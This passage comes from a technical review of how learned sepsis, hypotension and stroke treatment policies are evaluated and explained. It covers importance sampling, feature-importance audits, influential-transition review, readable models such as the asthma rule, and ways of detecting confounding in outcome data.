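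The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the plots do not explain individual recommendations, but rejected the claim that the plots should match. The forests predict different things, since some patients received a drug that the policy would have withheld and others did not receive one that it would have given. They are right that the plots need not match, although only refitting the forests with different random numbers would show how much of the difference is noise.

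The developers said the plots were meant to reveal why clinicians and the policy disagree. But each forest predicts the choices of either the clinicians or the policy, not where they differ. Suppose both start vasopressors whenever blood pressure is low, and the policy also starts them in the few patients with very high creatinine. Blood pressure would rank first in both plots, although the disagreements are due to creatinine. A forest fitted directly to the disagreements, as Gottesman and colleagues had suggested, would show creatinine's role.

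Jeter and colleagues also imagine a policy that follows clinicians but withdraws treatment from patients with many chronic illnesses. Komorowski and colleagues reply that a plot with chronic illness near the top would give exactly the information they want. However, a random forest's importance scores don't show whether a variable makes treatment more or less likely. Chronic illness could rank at the top whether the policy treats all chronically ill patients or none of them. An algorithm that attributed the deaths of frail patients to treatment might produce the second policy, and the plot would not distinguish it from the first.

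Ranking clinically sensible variables as most important is weak evidence that a policy is sound. Clinicians choose doses based on lactate, blood pressure and urine output, so a policy that copied clinicians would rely on these variables too. A policy that had learned from confounded outcomes would also rely on them, because these signs of severity are a source of the confounding.

### The high score for giving no drug

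The developers had also scored a policy that never gives fluid or vasopressors, and in most of the 500 models it scored higher than the clinicians. Jeter and colleagues asked how leaving septic patients untreated could be better on average and suspected a fault in the model or the scoring.

Komorowski and colleagues reply that importance sampling scores this policy only on patients who received no drug, who are the healthiest. For example, in the hypothetical group of 1,000 patients described earlier, clinicians gave a helpful drug mostly to the severe cases. Of the 800 untreated patients, 12% died, compared with 16.2% of the whole group. Never giving the drug therefore looks better than what clinicians did, although 18% of the group would have died if nobody had received it.

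Importance weights are supposed to correct this. If the state records severity, each of the 40 untreated severe cases gets a weight of 5, because only a fifth of severe patients went untreated, and the estimate returns to 18%. A high score for the no-drug policy therefore suggests that the correction failed. The states may mix severe and milder cases, which would also distort the AI policy's score. Or almost no severely ill patients may have gone untreated, which would mainly affect the no-drug policy. The reply explains which patients the estimate uses, but does not distinguish between these causes.

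A policy can recommend plenty of vasopressor and still get its score from an unusual group of patients. Komorowski and colleagues overlook this in their reply. They argue that if the bias towards healthy, untreated patients were strong, the AI policy would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. But the recommendations came from the transition table. Importance sampling, which produced the scores, affected the recommendations only through the choice among the 500 finished policies.

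Jeter and colleagues blur the same distinction when they describe importance sampling as part of training. Their worry about difficult cases is still reasonable, because patients whose clinicians treated them differently from what the policy recommends contribute little to its score, whatever their outcomes.

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's five developers, had found the same pattern in the same database. One of their estimators ranked never treating patients above every other policy. Their learned policy did recommend treatment, but the patients whose treatment matched it throughout had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 windows compared with 13 for all patients.

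The AI Clinician's developers softened their policy before scoring it, so that it took its preferred action 99% of the time and one of the 24 other actions the remaining 1%. This does little to broaden the sample. If the 1% is spread evenly, each other action has a probability of about 0.0004, so a single clinician action that differs from the preferred one makes the numerator of a patient's importance ratio nearly 2,400 times smaller than a match would.

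The 2018 paper also offered evidence that did not depend on these weights. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations, and it rose as doses went further above or below them. Gottesman and colleagues drew similar curves for their own learned policy, a policy that chose doses at random, and one that never treated anybody. All three curves were similarly U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

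This is because most doses are small and a few are very large, so nearly every recommended dose lies close to zero on the scale of the plot, and the gap between given and recommended doses is roughly the given dose. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. The reply also notes that the original plot averaged the gap over a patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as having received exactly the recommended amount. Komorowski and colleagues therefore drew new curves from the total absolute difference, but these still compare patients whom clinicians treated differently for reasons related to their illness.

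### A patient whose low pressure went untreated

Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version of the policy and examined its recommendations for a single patient. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of the time, but the policy recommended no treatment. They conclude that the policy had not learned that low pressure should be treated with vasopressors or fluid. They suggest that it had associated treatment with death and learned to avoid treating.

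This policy is different from the AI Clinician. Jeter and colleagues used one-hour windows and only the 5,366 patients who had received both drugs, 40% of whom died. Komorowski and colleagues object to drawing conclusions from one hand-picked patient in a different model. They also find it strange that the clinicians tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor. They think external factors probably explain this and that the patient perhaps should not have been in the training data.

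If they are right, the record omits a fact that would explain the treatment and perhaps the outcome, which would make that fact a hidden confounder. Looking at a single patient's chart raised a question that the importance plots had not, but neither group could answer it from the variables shown. One patient also cannot show how many similar cases influenced the policy.

Four-hour windows can also produce a misleading pattern. Suppose our patient's pressure falls to 50, a nurse starts norepinephrine, and the pressure recovers within minutes. The average pressure over the window may still be normal. As Jeter and colleagues point out, the record then pairs a normal pressure with a vasopressor, and a policy could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. An explanation tool could correctly show that the policy does this, but an analyst would need the readings from within the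 window to see why. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and call it a compromise between the available data and the speed of acute changes.

### Habits that the design lets in

The AI Clinician could recommend only treatments that clinicians had given relatively often to patients in the same state. Its developers discarded any transition seen fewer than five times. In the reply, they describe this as a safety measure, and it serves the same purpose as the threshold in batch-constrained Q-learning.

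The restriction also makes the policy reproduce clinicians' habits. Suppose that 400 patients in some state have low blood pressure and clinicians gave 396 of them a vasopressor. The four untreated patients cannot produce a transition with five cases, so withholding the drug is not a permitted option. The policy will recommend the drug in this state whether or not it helps. An importance plot would show low blood pressure as important, just as it would if training had compared the two options and found the drug better. To distinguish these cases, an analyst needs the list of treatments permitted in each state, which is part of the training procedure and does not appear in the plot.

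Clinicians' practice constrained the policy more in some states than in others. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians' decisions matched the recommended action. They take this as evidence that the policy does not suggest treatments that clinicians almost never used. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third, clinicians chose the recommended treatment at most 5% of the time. In those states, the policy was not copying clinicians' most common choice, and its estimates were based on a small share of the patients.

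Before training, the developers dealt with one known confounder, the withdrawal of treatment. They excluded patients whose treatment they counted as withdrawn, meaning those who had received vasopressors, were off them at the end of the data, and died within the following 24 hours.

Clinical knowledge made this possible without any explanation tool. But the definition has a drawback because it depends on the outcome. Among patients who came off vasopressors, it removes some who died and keeps those who recovered, so stopping the drug may look safer than it was. It also misses patients in comfort care who never received a vasopressor. A ranking of the variables that the finished policy uses would not reveal either problem.

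### Removing and shuffling inputs in a simulator

In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) avoided the problems of importance sampling by working in ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from the data of about 17,000 patients in the Boston database. These data were prepared in the same way as the AI Clinician's. COOL-MC combines explanation tools with a model checker, software that calculates exact probabilities in a fully specified random process such as this simulator.

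ICU-Sepsis has 717 states and the usual 25 actions. One state is a starting point, from which each simulated patient moves to one of 716 clusters with the frequencies seen at admission. The policy sees 47 clinical features, but each is an average over the patients in the cluster, so every simulated patient in a given cluster has the same 47 values.

Once a policy $\pi$ fixes the action in every state, the probability $p(s)$ of surviving from state $s$ follows from

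$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, p(s'),$$

where $T$ is the simulator's table of transition probabilities, and $p$ equals 1 for survival and 0 for death. The model checker solves these equations for all states together. Over all possible policies, the highest survival probability is 0.8751 and the lowest is 0.633.

Gross first used the model checker to find an optimal policy, a list with one action for each state number. Gross then trained a neural network to predict the listed action from the 47 features, and trained it further in the simulator for 25,000 simulated stays, while a safety mechanism replaced any suboptimal choice with an optimal one. The network reached a survival probability of 0.8751, equal to the optimum. It recommended no treatment in 32.4% of states and the maximum dose of both drugs in 2.8%.

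To measure what the network relied on, Gross removed one feature at a time. Each unit $j$ in the network's first layer computes

$$h_j = g\Bigl(\sum_i W_{ji} f_i + b_j\Bigr),$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $W_{ji}$ is the weight on it, $b_j$ is a constant and $g$ is a fixed function. Setting $W_{ji}$ to zero for every unit cuts feature $i$ off from the network, which is the same as telling the network that the feature is zero for every patient. Gross did not retrain the network. The altered network picks an action in each state, and the model checker recalculates survival. Removing the total fluid given in the previous four hours caused the largest fall.

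Gross also computed permutation importance for each state by replacing one feature's value with its values in other states and measuring how much the choice of action changed. The previous fluid dose ranked first in 93.4% of states. A simulated patient was certain to pass through at least one of these states, but this adds little because so few states are exceptions.

Gross infers from these results that the policy may have learned a simple rule of continuing or adjusting the doses the patient has just received, instead of responding to changes in organ function. Later in the paper, Gross states more firmly that the policy relies almost entirely on dosing history. Gross warns that such a policy could fail where dosing history and the patient's condition are less closely linked than in the simulator.

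### Whether the policy learned a dosing rule

Both methods support the finding that Gross's network uses the previous fluid dose. The inference about a dosing rule is much weaker, partly because this network imitated the output of an optimisation algorithm, whereas the network in the driving example of causal confusion imitated a person. Gross's network therefore could not have directly copied clinicians' tendency to repeat their own orders. Clinicians' habits could still have affected it through the simulator, whose transition probabilities describe what happened to patients under the treatments that clinicians chose.

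The network may also have used the fluid dose only to recognise the state. It had to give the right answer for just 716 fixed lists of numbers, and by a rough count it has more than 800,000 weights. The table shows four invented states.

| State | Fluid in the last window | Mean pressure | Optimal fluid level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 mL | 71 mmHg | 0 |
| B | 350 mL | 70 mmHg | 4 |
| C | 800 mL | 72 mmHg | 0 |
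| D | 1,500 mL | 71 mmHg | 4 |

A network can distinguish these states by the previous fluid dose and look up the right action for each. Shuffling the doses would often change its choice, so the previous dose would rank first in importance in every state. But the network would be using the dose only as an identifier, like a serial number, and not continuing or adjusting it in any consistent way. To test for a dosing rule, one could compare the recommended fluid level with the previous dose across all 716 states. If the network had learned to continue treatment, the two would rise together.

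Removing or shuffling a feature also gives the network inputs that did not occur in training. The simulator contains no patient with the fluid dose of state D and the other 46 values of state A. The network's choice for such a patient may be arbitrary, and a large change in its choices may reflect that arbitrariness more than any rule it follows for real states. Setting the dose to zero causes the same problem unless some state with similar other features has a dose near zero.

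Retraining the network without the previous dose would be more informative. If no two clusters have identical averages on the remaining 46 features, a large enough network can still distinguish every state and choose the same actions, so it could reach 0.8751 again. The fall in survival that Gross measured shows how much the trained network relies on the previous dose, but it does not establish that the optimal policy requires it.

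The previous dose can also rank first even if the network relies heavily on the physiological features as a group. Many of the 47 features overlap in what they measure about how sick the patient is, such as several blood pressures and a severity score calculated partly from them. Removing one of these may change little because the others remain. To support the claim that the policy neglects the patient's condition, Gross would have to remove all the physiological features at once and compare the result with removing all the dosing features.

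Tools that examine a network's activations would have a similar problem here. Each state has only one list of features, so activations that identify the state also determine its lactate, blood pressure and previous dose. A probe could recover any of these features, including ones that don't influence the recommendation.

Relying on the previous dose does no harm in the simulator, because no other policy achieves higher survival there. Whether it would harm patients depends on conditions outside the simulator. The warning about other hospitals is plausible, and one could test it by running the same network in a second simulator built from records in which clinicians gave fluid differently.

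The simulator's own treatment effects are also uncertain, because confounding in the records carries over into its transition probabilities. Gottesman and colleagues found that a model built in a similar way from the Boston records was far too optimistic. Its best policy had an estimated value of about 70 on a scale where preventing every death would have been worth about 50. Even when survival is calculated exactly in such a model, the result may not hold for real patients. Gross therefore warns against using results from ICU-Sepsis to guide treatment.

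### Showing clinicians the records that matter most

The audits so far examine the inputs of a policy. An auditor can also look for the past cases that most affect its estimated performance and ask a clinician whether they are believable. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a method for this. A transition is one step in a patient's record. Its influence is the change in the policy's estimated value when it is left out,

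$$I_j = \hat v_{-j} - \hat v,$$

and the method flags a transition if this change exceeds 5% of the estimate.

They derived exact formulas for this change for several evaluation methods. In the version they applied to patients, the value of a treatment in a given state is the average over similar past cases. If four cases average 70 and one of them contributed 10, leaving it out raises the average by $(70-10)/3 = 20$. With 61 cases, the same omission raises the average by 1. Influence is therefore greatest where few similar cases exist and the outcome was unusual. Leaving out a case also changes the values of earlier states that depend on this one.

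They first tested the method on a simulated cancer, where they could calculate the true value of a policy. With ample data, the estimate was less than 1% off and the method flagged nothing. With less data, the estimate was 38% off, and the method flagged a sequence that ended in a state with no comparable cases. When a few extreme outliers put the estimate 23% off, the method flagged those outliers. In another dataset, where the estimate was 8% off, it flagged several patients whose response was typical, and a clinician reviewing them could have confirmed that the evaluation depended on ordinary cases.

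The next test used patients with low blood pressure in the Boston database. The policy gave each patient the treatment that clinicians had chosen most often in the 50 most similar cases, and the reward depended on the patient's next blood pressure. The method flagged six of 6,863 transitions from 346 patients. An intensive care specialist reviewed all six, and the paper describes two in detail.

In one of these, a patient's blood pressure dropped sharply and nobody treated it. This step accounted for 29% of the estimated value. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, so the specialist judged that the reading was an error or a brief, unimportant dip. The researchers replaced it with the last normal reading, 80 mmHg, and the method no longer flagged the step. In the other, a patient's consciousness and blood pressure worsened suddenly, but the record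 showed no treatment until the next step. The specialist attributed this to a wrong timestamp. After the researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, the method no longer flagged this case either.

These discoveries are useful, and they required a specialist's judgement as well as a calculation. The second correction is risky, however, because the researchers changed the record to match the specialist's expectation that clinicians would treat such a patient at once. If the treatment really was late, they replaced a rare example of delayed treatment with one of normal practice. The flag's disappearance doesn't show that the correction was right, since making an unusual record more ordinary tends to reduce its influence either way.

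Both faults were errors in the data. Confounding is harder to find this way when it is spread over many patients. In world A from the earlier example, the policy's estimated survival of 76% comes from 500 untreated patients. Leaving out one patient who died raises the estimate to 76.15%, a relative change of 0.2%, and leaving out a survivor changes it less. The method would therefore flag no one, even though the policy's true survival rate is 60%. Under the paper's guidelines, an evaluation without influential transitions appears reliable, though Gottesman and colleagues caution that it could fail in other ways.

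The method is more likely to reveal confounding that enters through a handful of patients. If the score of a policy that withholds vasopressors in severe shock depended on three untreated patients, their records would probably come up for review. The specialist's display showed treatments, blood pressure, urine output and level of consciousness, but the specialist would also need the clinical notes to find out that a family had agreed to comfort care. The evaluation method also affects which patients are reviewed. In the cancer simulation, three versions of importance sampling each produced a different list of the five most influential patients, so a reviewer working from one list might never see the patient at the top of another.

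## Policies and models that can be read directly

The random forests fitted to the AI Clinician ranked the variables behind its choices but did not show whether each one made treatment more or less likely. A model that people can read directly avoids this problem because it needs no separate explanation. In the best-known case of a confounded medical model, researchers found the problem by reading one of the model's rules.

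### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers from several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system learned if-then rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

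The pattern was real because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their risk below the average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from AAAS, reports that nobody needed medical training to question the rule, but explaining it required doctors. They considered it at the next project meeting and said it was probably a true pattern, because of where hospitals sent such patients. The records could not have supplied this reason, since none of the 46 features that Caruana and colleagues list for one of the project's datasets records intensive care.

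The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have fixed this, for example by retraining without the asthma column, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had seen. A network might have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they also receive aggressive treatment. The team therefore continued only with readable models such as logistic regression. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could see the asthma weight and change it.

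Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, 11% of whom died. It adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of death. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model has 56 terms, few enough to look at one by one, and its asthma term again lowered the risk. An expert can set that term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The data can't show how far to raise it, because that depends on how asthma patients would fare with ordinary care, which few of them seem to have received.

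Editing the asthma term differs from retraining the model without the asthma column. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining without a feature changes the other curves, so the terms for wheezing or chronic lung disease might include part of the asthma effect.

Reading the rest of the model revealed two more suspect terms that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also get earlier or more aggressive care. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors seldom order the test for patients who look healthy. They don't list this term among those that may need repair, so the model kept a visible effect of doctors' judgement. Whether such a term is a fault depends on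 how the model is used. Caruana (2022) considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, but not for treatment decisions.

Larger models are harder to check. The same researchers built a model of hospital readmission with 4,456 terms, and for each patient they show only the six that raise the risk most. For one patient, all six were drugs, most of them used in cancer treatment. Caruana and colleagues stress that the model only associates high doses with readmission, and that experts have to work out the causes.

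### Nineteen decisions about low blood pressure

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a readable policy that chooses treatments, whereas the pneumonia model only predicts deaths. Their paper, *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, uses 15,653 intensive care stays from the Boston database, divided into hours. The policy can choose fluids, vasopressors, both, or no treatment.

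Their policy makes its own recommendations only where clinicians disagreed, and follows clinicians' usual practice everywhere else. To find where clinicians disagreed, they learned a measure of similarity between patients, weighting the recorded features so that similar patients would tend to have received the same treatment. They marked a moment as a decision point if clinicians had given each of at least two treatments to 20 or more very similar patients. They then grouped the decision points, which reduced 102,844 moments of low blood pressure to 19 regions.

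A clinician can check all 19 recommendations and see the average measurements of the patients behind each one. The similarity measure also accounts for some of the confounding, because it gives most weight to recorded features that influenced treatment. But the researchers required a further split only when a region's treatment groups differed by more than 1 on a standardised scale for some feature. Statisticians comparing treated and untreated patients usually aim for a difference of 0.1 or less, so patients in the same region could still differ considerably in recorded severity.

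The researchers trained three policies with different rewards. The policies scored between −0.48 and −0.30 by weighted importance sampling, compared with −0.67 for clinicians. The effective sample sizes were 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for the clinicians' policy, so these estimates are based on far more patients than is usual for learned policies.

Zhang and colleagues then inspected the recommendations in region 2, where blood pressure was only slightly low and lactate and urine output were not worrying. Clinicians tended to give vasopressors, but two of the three policies recommended no treatment. The researchers consider this recommendation reasonable and point to a trend towards less treatment in intensive care.

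Regions 17 and 18 contained the patients with the most severe low blood pressure. Two policies recommended no treatment for them, although clinicians were divided. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save these patients, and that the algorithm learned that treatment brings little benefit.

Confounding could produce the same advice if clinicians treated the sickest patients within each region. The reward could also produce it. One of the two policies was trained to raise blood pressure. Its reward at each step was between −1 and 0, depending on the average pressure in the next region, with −1 for death and 0 for survival. Suppose an untreated patient dies at once and scores −1, while a treated patient passes through three more regions, which score −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4, and then survives. The treated patient's total is −1.5 before discounting, which is worse than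 the score for dying at once. A policy trained on this reward might therefore withhold treatment because treatment prolongs life. The recommendation is easy to read, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

Zhang and colleagues looked for outside evidence by reviewing the clinical notes of 50 patients whose clinicians had acted differently from the policy. The notes contained general plans, such as weaning the patient off the vasopressor, but no reasons for specific actions. The researchers accept that some regions may well have hidden confounders.

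### Recommending what most clinicians do

Matsson and colleagues built their policies explicitly from clinicians' choices. They fitted decision trees to the treatments given to 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis. The trees sort patients into groups, and the new policy allows only the $k$ most common treatments in each group, keeping their relative frequencies. If clinicians chose drugs A, B and C for 50%, 30% and 20% of a group, a policy with $k=2$ would choose A with probability 0.625 and B with probability 0.375.

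In an ordinary decision tree for arthritis, the previous treatment dominated one side, because patients usually stay on a drug that works. Matsson and colleagues therefore use separate trees to predict a patient's first treatment, whether she later switches, and what she switches to. For arthritis, these trees predicted clinicians' choices better than a recurrent network did (an AUC of 0.949 compared with 0.918). For sepsis they were slightly worse (0.868 compared with 0.881), so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy much.

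This design shows why the policy uses a feature. If the policy relies on the previous treatment, that is because clinicians' choices followed the previous treatment. The design does not show whether patients would benefit from following the majority, so the researchers estimated this by weighted importance sampling. The table shows their results for sepsis, on a scale where survival counts as 100 and death as −100.

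| Sepsis policy | Average estimated value | Middle half of the estimates | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 71.6 | 70.7 to 72.2 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 66.8 to 82.9 | 64 |
| Three most common treatments | 75.1 | 73.7 to 76.6 | 629 |
| Best average outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 68.5 to 95.5 | 7 |
| Deep Q-learning | 89.3 | 70.9 to 98.9 | 2 |
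| Random treatment | 97.9 | 59.7 to 99.6 | 2 |

Choosing treatments at random gets the highest estimate, but that estimate is based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. The estimate for the three most common treatments is based on hundreds of patients and is only a little higher than the clinicians' score.

For arthritis, the policy of choosing the most common treatment scored clearly better than clinicians (0.7 compared with −1.1, with an effective sample size of 406). But the most common choice is often to continue the current drug, and patients continue a drug when they are doing well on it. Unless the recorded state fully captures how well they are doing, the policy gets credit for the good results that led clinicians to continue the drug.

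Matsson and colleagues warn that hidden confounders could also inflate the estimate for the policy that picks the treatment with the best average outcome. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, Matsson (2025) argues that a readable model of clinicians' choices helps people judge whether the state includes every confounder. For instance, a doctor reading a decision tree of clinicians' vasopressor choices may notice that it has no split on whether the patient had asked for limited treatment.

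### Shallow trees fitted to a deep Q-network

Researchers can also train a network first and then turn it into a readable tree. Lan, Yu and Charles did this for sepsis in *From Black Box to Bedside*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They used Q-learning to train neural networks (deep Q-networks) on patient data from the Boston database, then *distilled* the networks into shallow decision trees that served as surrogate models. The trees' fidelity was at least 0.998, where 1 means a perfect match with the network.

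The networks' agreement with clinicians rose from 0.231 to 0.906 when the researchers added behaviour cloning to the training. Methods of this kind typically minimise a sum,

$$L = L_Q + \lambda L_{BC},$$

where $L_Q$ measures the error in the estimated values, $L_{BC}$ is a penalty for departing from the clinicians' recorded choices, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Higher agreement is exactly what the penalty is meant to produce. A second workshop paper, by Lan, Yu and Charles, in *Black Box to Bedside*, gives the same figures, and both papers present the rise as an improvement that did not lower the policy's value.

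If fidelity and agreement are both measured as shares of the same decisions, the tree differs from the network in at most 0.2% of them, so it matches clinicians in at least 90.4%. Someone who reads this tree to find out what the network learned will mostly find a description of clinical practice.

### Why researchers count agreement as a merit

Agreement with clinicians is desirable because it makes importance sampling more reliable, as the effective sample sizes in the sepsis table show, and keeps a policy away from untried treatments. Most of what clinicians do is also probably sensible.

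Agreement with clinicians is still not a measure of good judgement, because a match counts the same whether the clinicians were right or were following a custom. Agreement can also be high for trivial reasons. In Zhang and colleagues' data, patients received no treatment in 83% of the hours, so a policy that never treated anyone would agree with clinicians 83% of the time. Ren and Liao make a related criticism of metrics that reward imitation. When they changed patients' recorded lactate, one of the two sepsis policies they audited lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, contrary to treatment guidelines. A policy that had copied clinicians' withdrawal of treatment in comfort care would agree with them completely on those patients.

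*Delphi* (Tao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) combines a Q-network with readable rules, such as giving a medium vasopressor dose when blood pressure is low and lactate is high. Some rules come from clinical guidelines and others from a trained Q-network. The researchers give the Q-network's rules a confidence score based on how often they occur and discard rare ones, so a frequent habit can earn high confidence. They also score a policy as better when its doses are closer to those of clinicians.

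### Two trees side by side

A reviewer can learn more by comparing a tree of the behaviour policy with a tree of the learned policy. In the following invented example, both trees are about whether to give a vasopressor.

| Patients | What clinicians did | What the learned policy recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor already running | Continued it in 92% of cases | Continue |
| None running, mean pressure 65 or above | Gave none in 97% | Give none |
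| None running, pressure below 65, lactate 2 or above | Started it in 50% | Start |
| None running, pressure below 65, lactate below 2 | Started it in 50% | Give none |

The clinicians' tree splits on whether the drug is running and on blood pressure. The policy's tree has both of these splits and adds one on lactate.

The shared splits suggest imitation, especially the one on the running drug. Clinicians stopped the drug in only 8% of cases, so the records contain little evidence about what happens when they do. But a policy that had learned from outcomes would also share these splits if the clinicians were right. Researchers who use Lan and colleagues' method can help separate the two possibilities by training one network with the imitation penalty and one without it, then distilling each into a tree. A split that appears only with the penalty probably comes from imitation, while one that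 appears in both trees may come from outcomes, which could themselves be confounded.

The policy can't have copied the lactate split, because clinicians started the drug equally often on both sides of it. The split therefore needs causal evidence that patients with a normal lactate do better without the drug. The reviewer should first check that the two trees disagree about actual patients, since trees that split on different but correlated measurements can express nearly the same rule. Matsson proposes checking this with a small set of typical cases that shows where a new policy departs from practice.

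Many clinicians would accept the lactate rule without asking for evidence, because a normal lactate suggests that the tissues are getting enough oxygen and avoiding unnecessary drugs is reasonable advice. Suppose that the group with low blood pressure and normal lactate contains 400 patients. Half look well at the bedside and half look unwell, but nobody records which. Clinicians start the drug in 20% of those who look well and 80% of those who look unwell.

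| | Treated | Survivors among treated | Untreated | Survivors among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks well | 40 | 38 (95%) | 160 | 144 (90%) |
| Looks unwell | 160 | 128 (80%) | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| All | 200 | 166 (83%) | 200 | 172 (86%) |

As in world A, the drug helps both kinds of patient, but untreated patients do better in the recorded totals, so the algorithm learns to withhold it. Following this advice would lower survival in the group from 84.5% to 80%, whereas treating everyone would raise it to 87.5%. The rule is short and medically plausible, and the tree represents the policy exactly, so someone inspecting it would find nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues accepted the advice for region 2 on similar grounds, and the average measurements they inspected can't rule out the same error.

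The asthma rule attracted attention because confounding had made a danger look like a protection, but confounding can also exaggerate something doctors already believe. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps at around age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently and so increase their risk, although the jump could also be an artefact of the model. Everyone expects very old patients to be at high risk, so only the abruptness of the jump gave a reason to question it. The researchers also fitted the model with smoother curves, a common choice for readable models of this type, and these missed some of the detail.

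## Statistical tests for confounding in a learned policy

A confounded rule can look sound to a reader, so researchers also check the data and outcomes without considering how the model reaches its recommendations. They may look for benefits that the treatment could not have caused, or calculate how much hidden confounding it would take to overturn a result.

### A gain that shrank in a stroke registry

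*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) trained policies to choose drugs after an ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery reduces blood flow to part of the brain. The data cover 44,894 patients admitted to 20 large South Korean hospitals from April 2018 onwards. Each policy takes 421 features as input and chooses among six options, such as two antiplatelet drugs together or an anticoagulant with a statin. It chooses once in the acute phase and once at discharge.

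The reward depends mainly on the modified Rankin scale (mRS), which grades disability three months later from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard version of the final reward is

$$-\frac{\text{mRS}}{6} - 0.3\,[\text{death}] + 0.1\,[\text{mRS} \le 1],$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Rhee scored policies by fitted Q-evaluation and defined the gain as the learned policy's value minus the doctors'.

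The study tests five families of algorithm and 14 rewards, but not every combination. When all five families used the same reward, none showed a reliable gain over doctors. The later comparisons use conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of treatments that are rare in the records. With the standard reward, conservative Q-learning showed a gain of +0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for patients who deteriorated within 72 hours raised the gain to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The larger gain equals only about 0.06 points on the Rankin scale, but a reader could take its p-value as evidence that the policy outperforms doctors.

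Rhee suspected that the reward mostly measured how sick patients had been at the start. To test this, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's Rankin score without seeing the treatment, and replaced the final reward with

$$-\frac{\text{mRS} - \hat f(x_0)}{6},$$

where $\hat f(x_0)$ is the predicted score. A patient now earns credit only for doing better than expected. After a similar subtraction from the deterioration penalty, the gain was +0.0025 (p = 0.291).

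A two-by-two experiment separated the effects of the changes. The table gives the gain for each reward.

| Early deterioration | Raw Rankin score | Predicted score subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +0.0069 | +0.0033 |
| Penalty | +0.0101 | −0.0065 |
| Penalty minus its predicted value | not reported | +0.0025 |

Subtracting the predicted score lowered the gain by 0.0036 without the penalty and by 0.0166 with it, an average of 0.0101 (p = 0.001). Rhee says the experiment compares the raw penalty with the adjusted one, but the published average and interaction match the comparison of no penalty with the raw penalty in the top two rows.

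Rhee also reports that prognosis in the final reward accounts for 218.6% of the fall in the gain from +0.0101 to +0.0025. The figure exceeds 100% because the first subtraction lowered the gain to −0.0065, which would make the policy worse than doctors, and the second, an adjustment to a secondary penalty, raised it by 0.0090. The second change is larger than the whole fall, which suggests that the estimates are unstable.

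### What subtracting a prognosis can change

Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*. In this account, the raw reward carries patients' severity into the policy's score even when the records include severity. That can't be the whole explanation. The learned policy and the doctors start with the same patients, so any quantity $f(s_0)$ that depends only on the initial state has the same average under both:

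$$E_{\pi}[R - f(s_0)] - E_{\pi_b}[R - f(s_0)] = E_{\pi}[R] - E_{\pi_b}[R].$$

For example, if a patient would score 2 with one drug and 3 with another, the difference is one point whether or not we first subtract an expected score of 2.5 from both. An accurate evaluation would report the same gain before and after the subtraction, so something else must have changed.

The adjusted reward also dropped the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a near-complete recovery, so the two rewards value outcomes differently. A second analysis, of disability after one year in 35,744 patients, used neither term in either reward. The gain still fell after adjustment, from +0.0133 (p = 0.001) to −0.0004 (p = 0.843), so the dropped terms are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

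The prognosis model also used 743 features, compared with 421 in the policy's state. If one of the additional features influenced both treatment and outcome, it was a hidden confounder for the policy, and subtracting its predicted contribution would remove some real bias. The cause of the stroke is a likely example, since it affects both prescribing and prognosis, and doctors settle it only at discharge. The appendices don't make clear whether the prognosis model also used the patient's severity and disability scores at discharge. If it did, the subtraction would also have removed any benefit that acute treatment had already produced.

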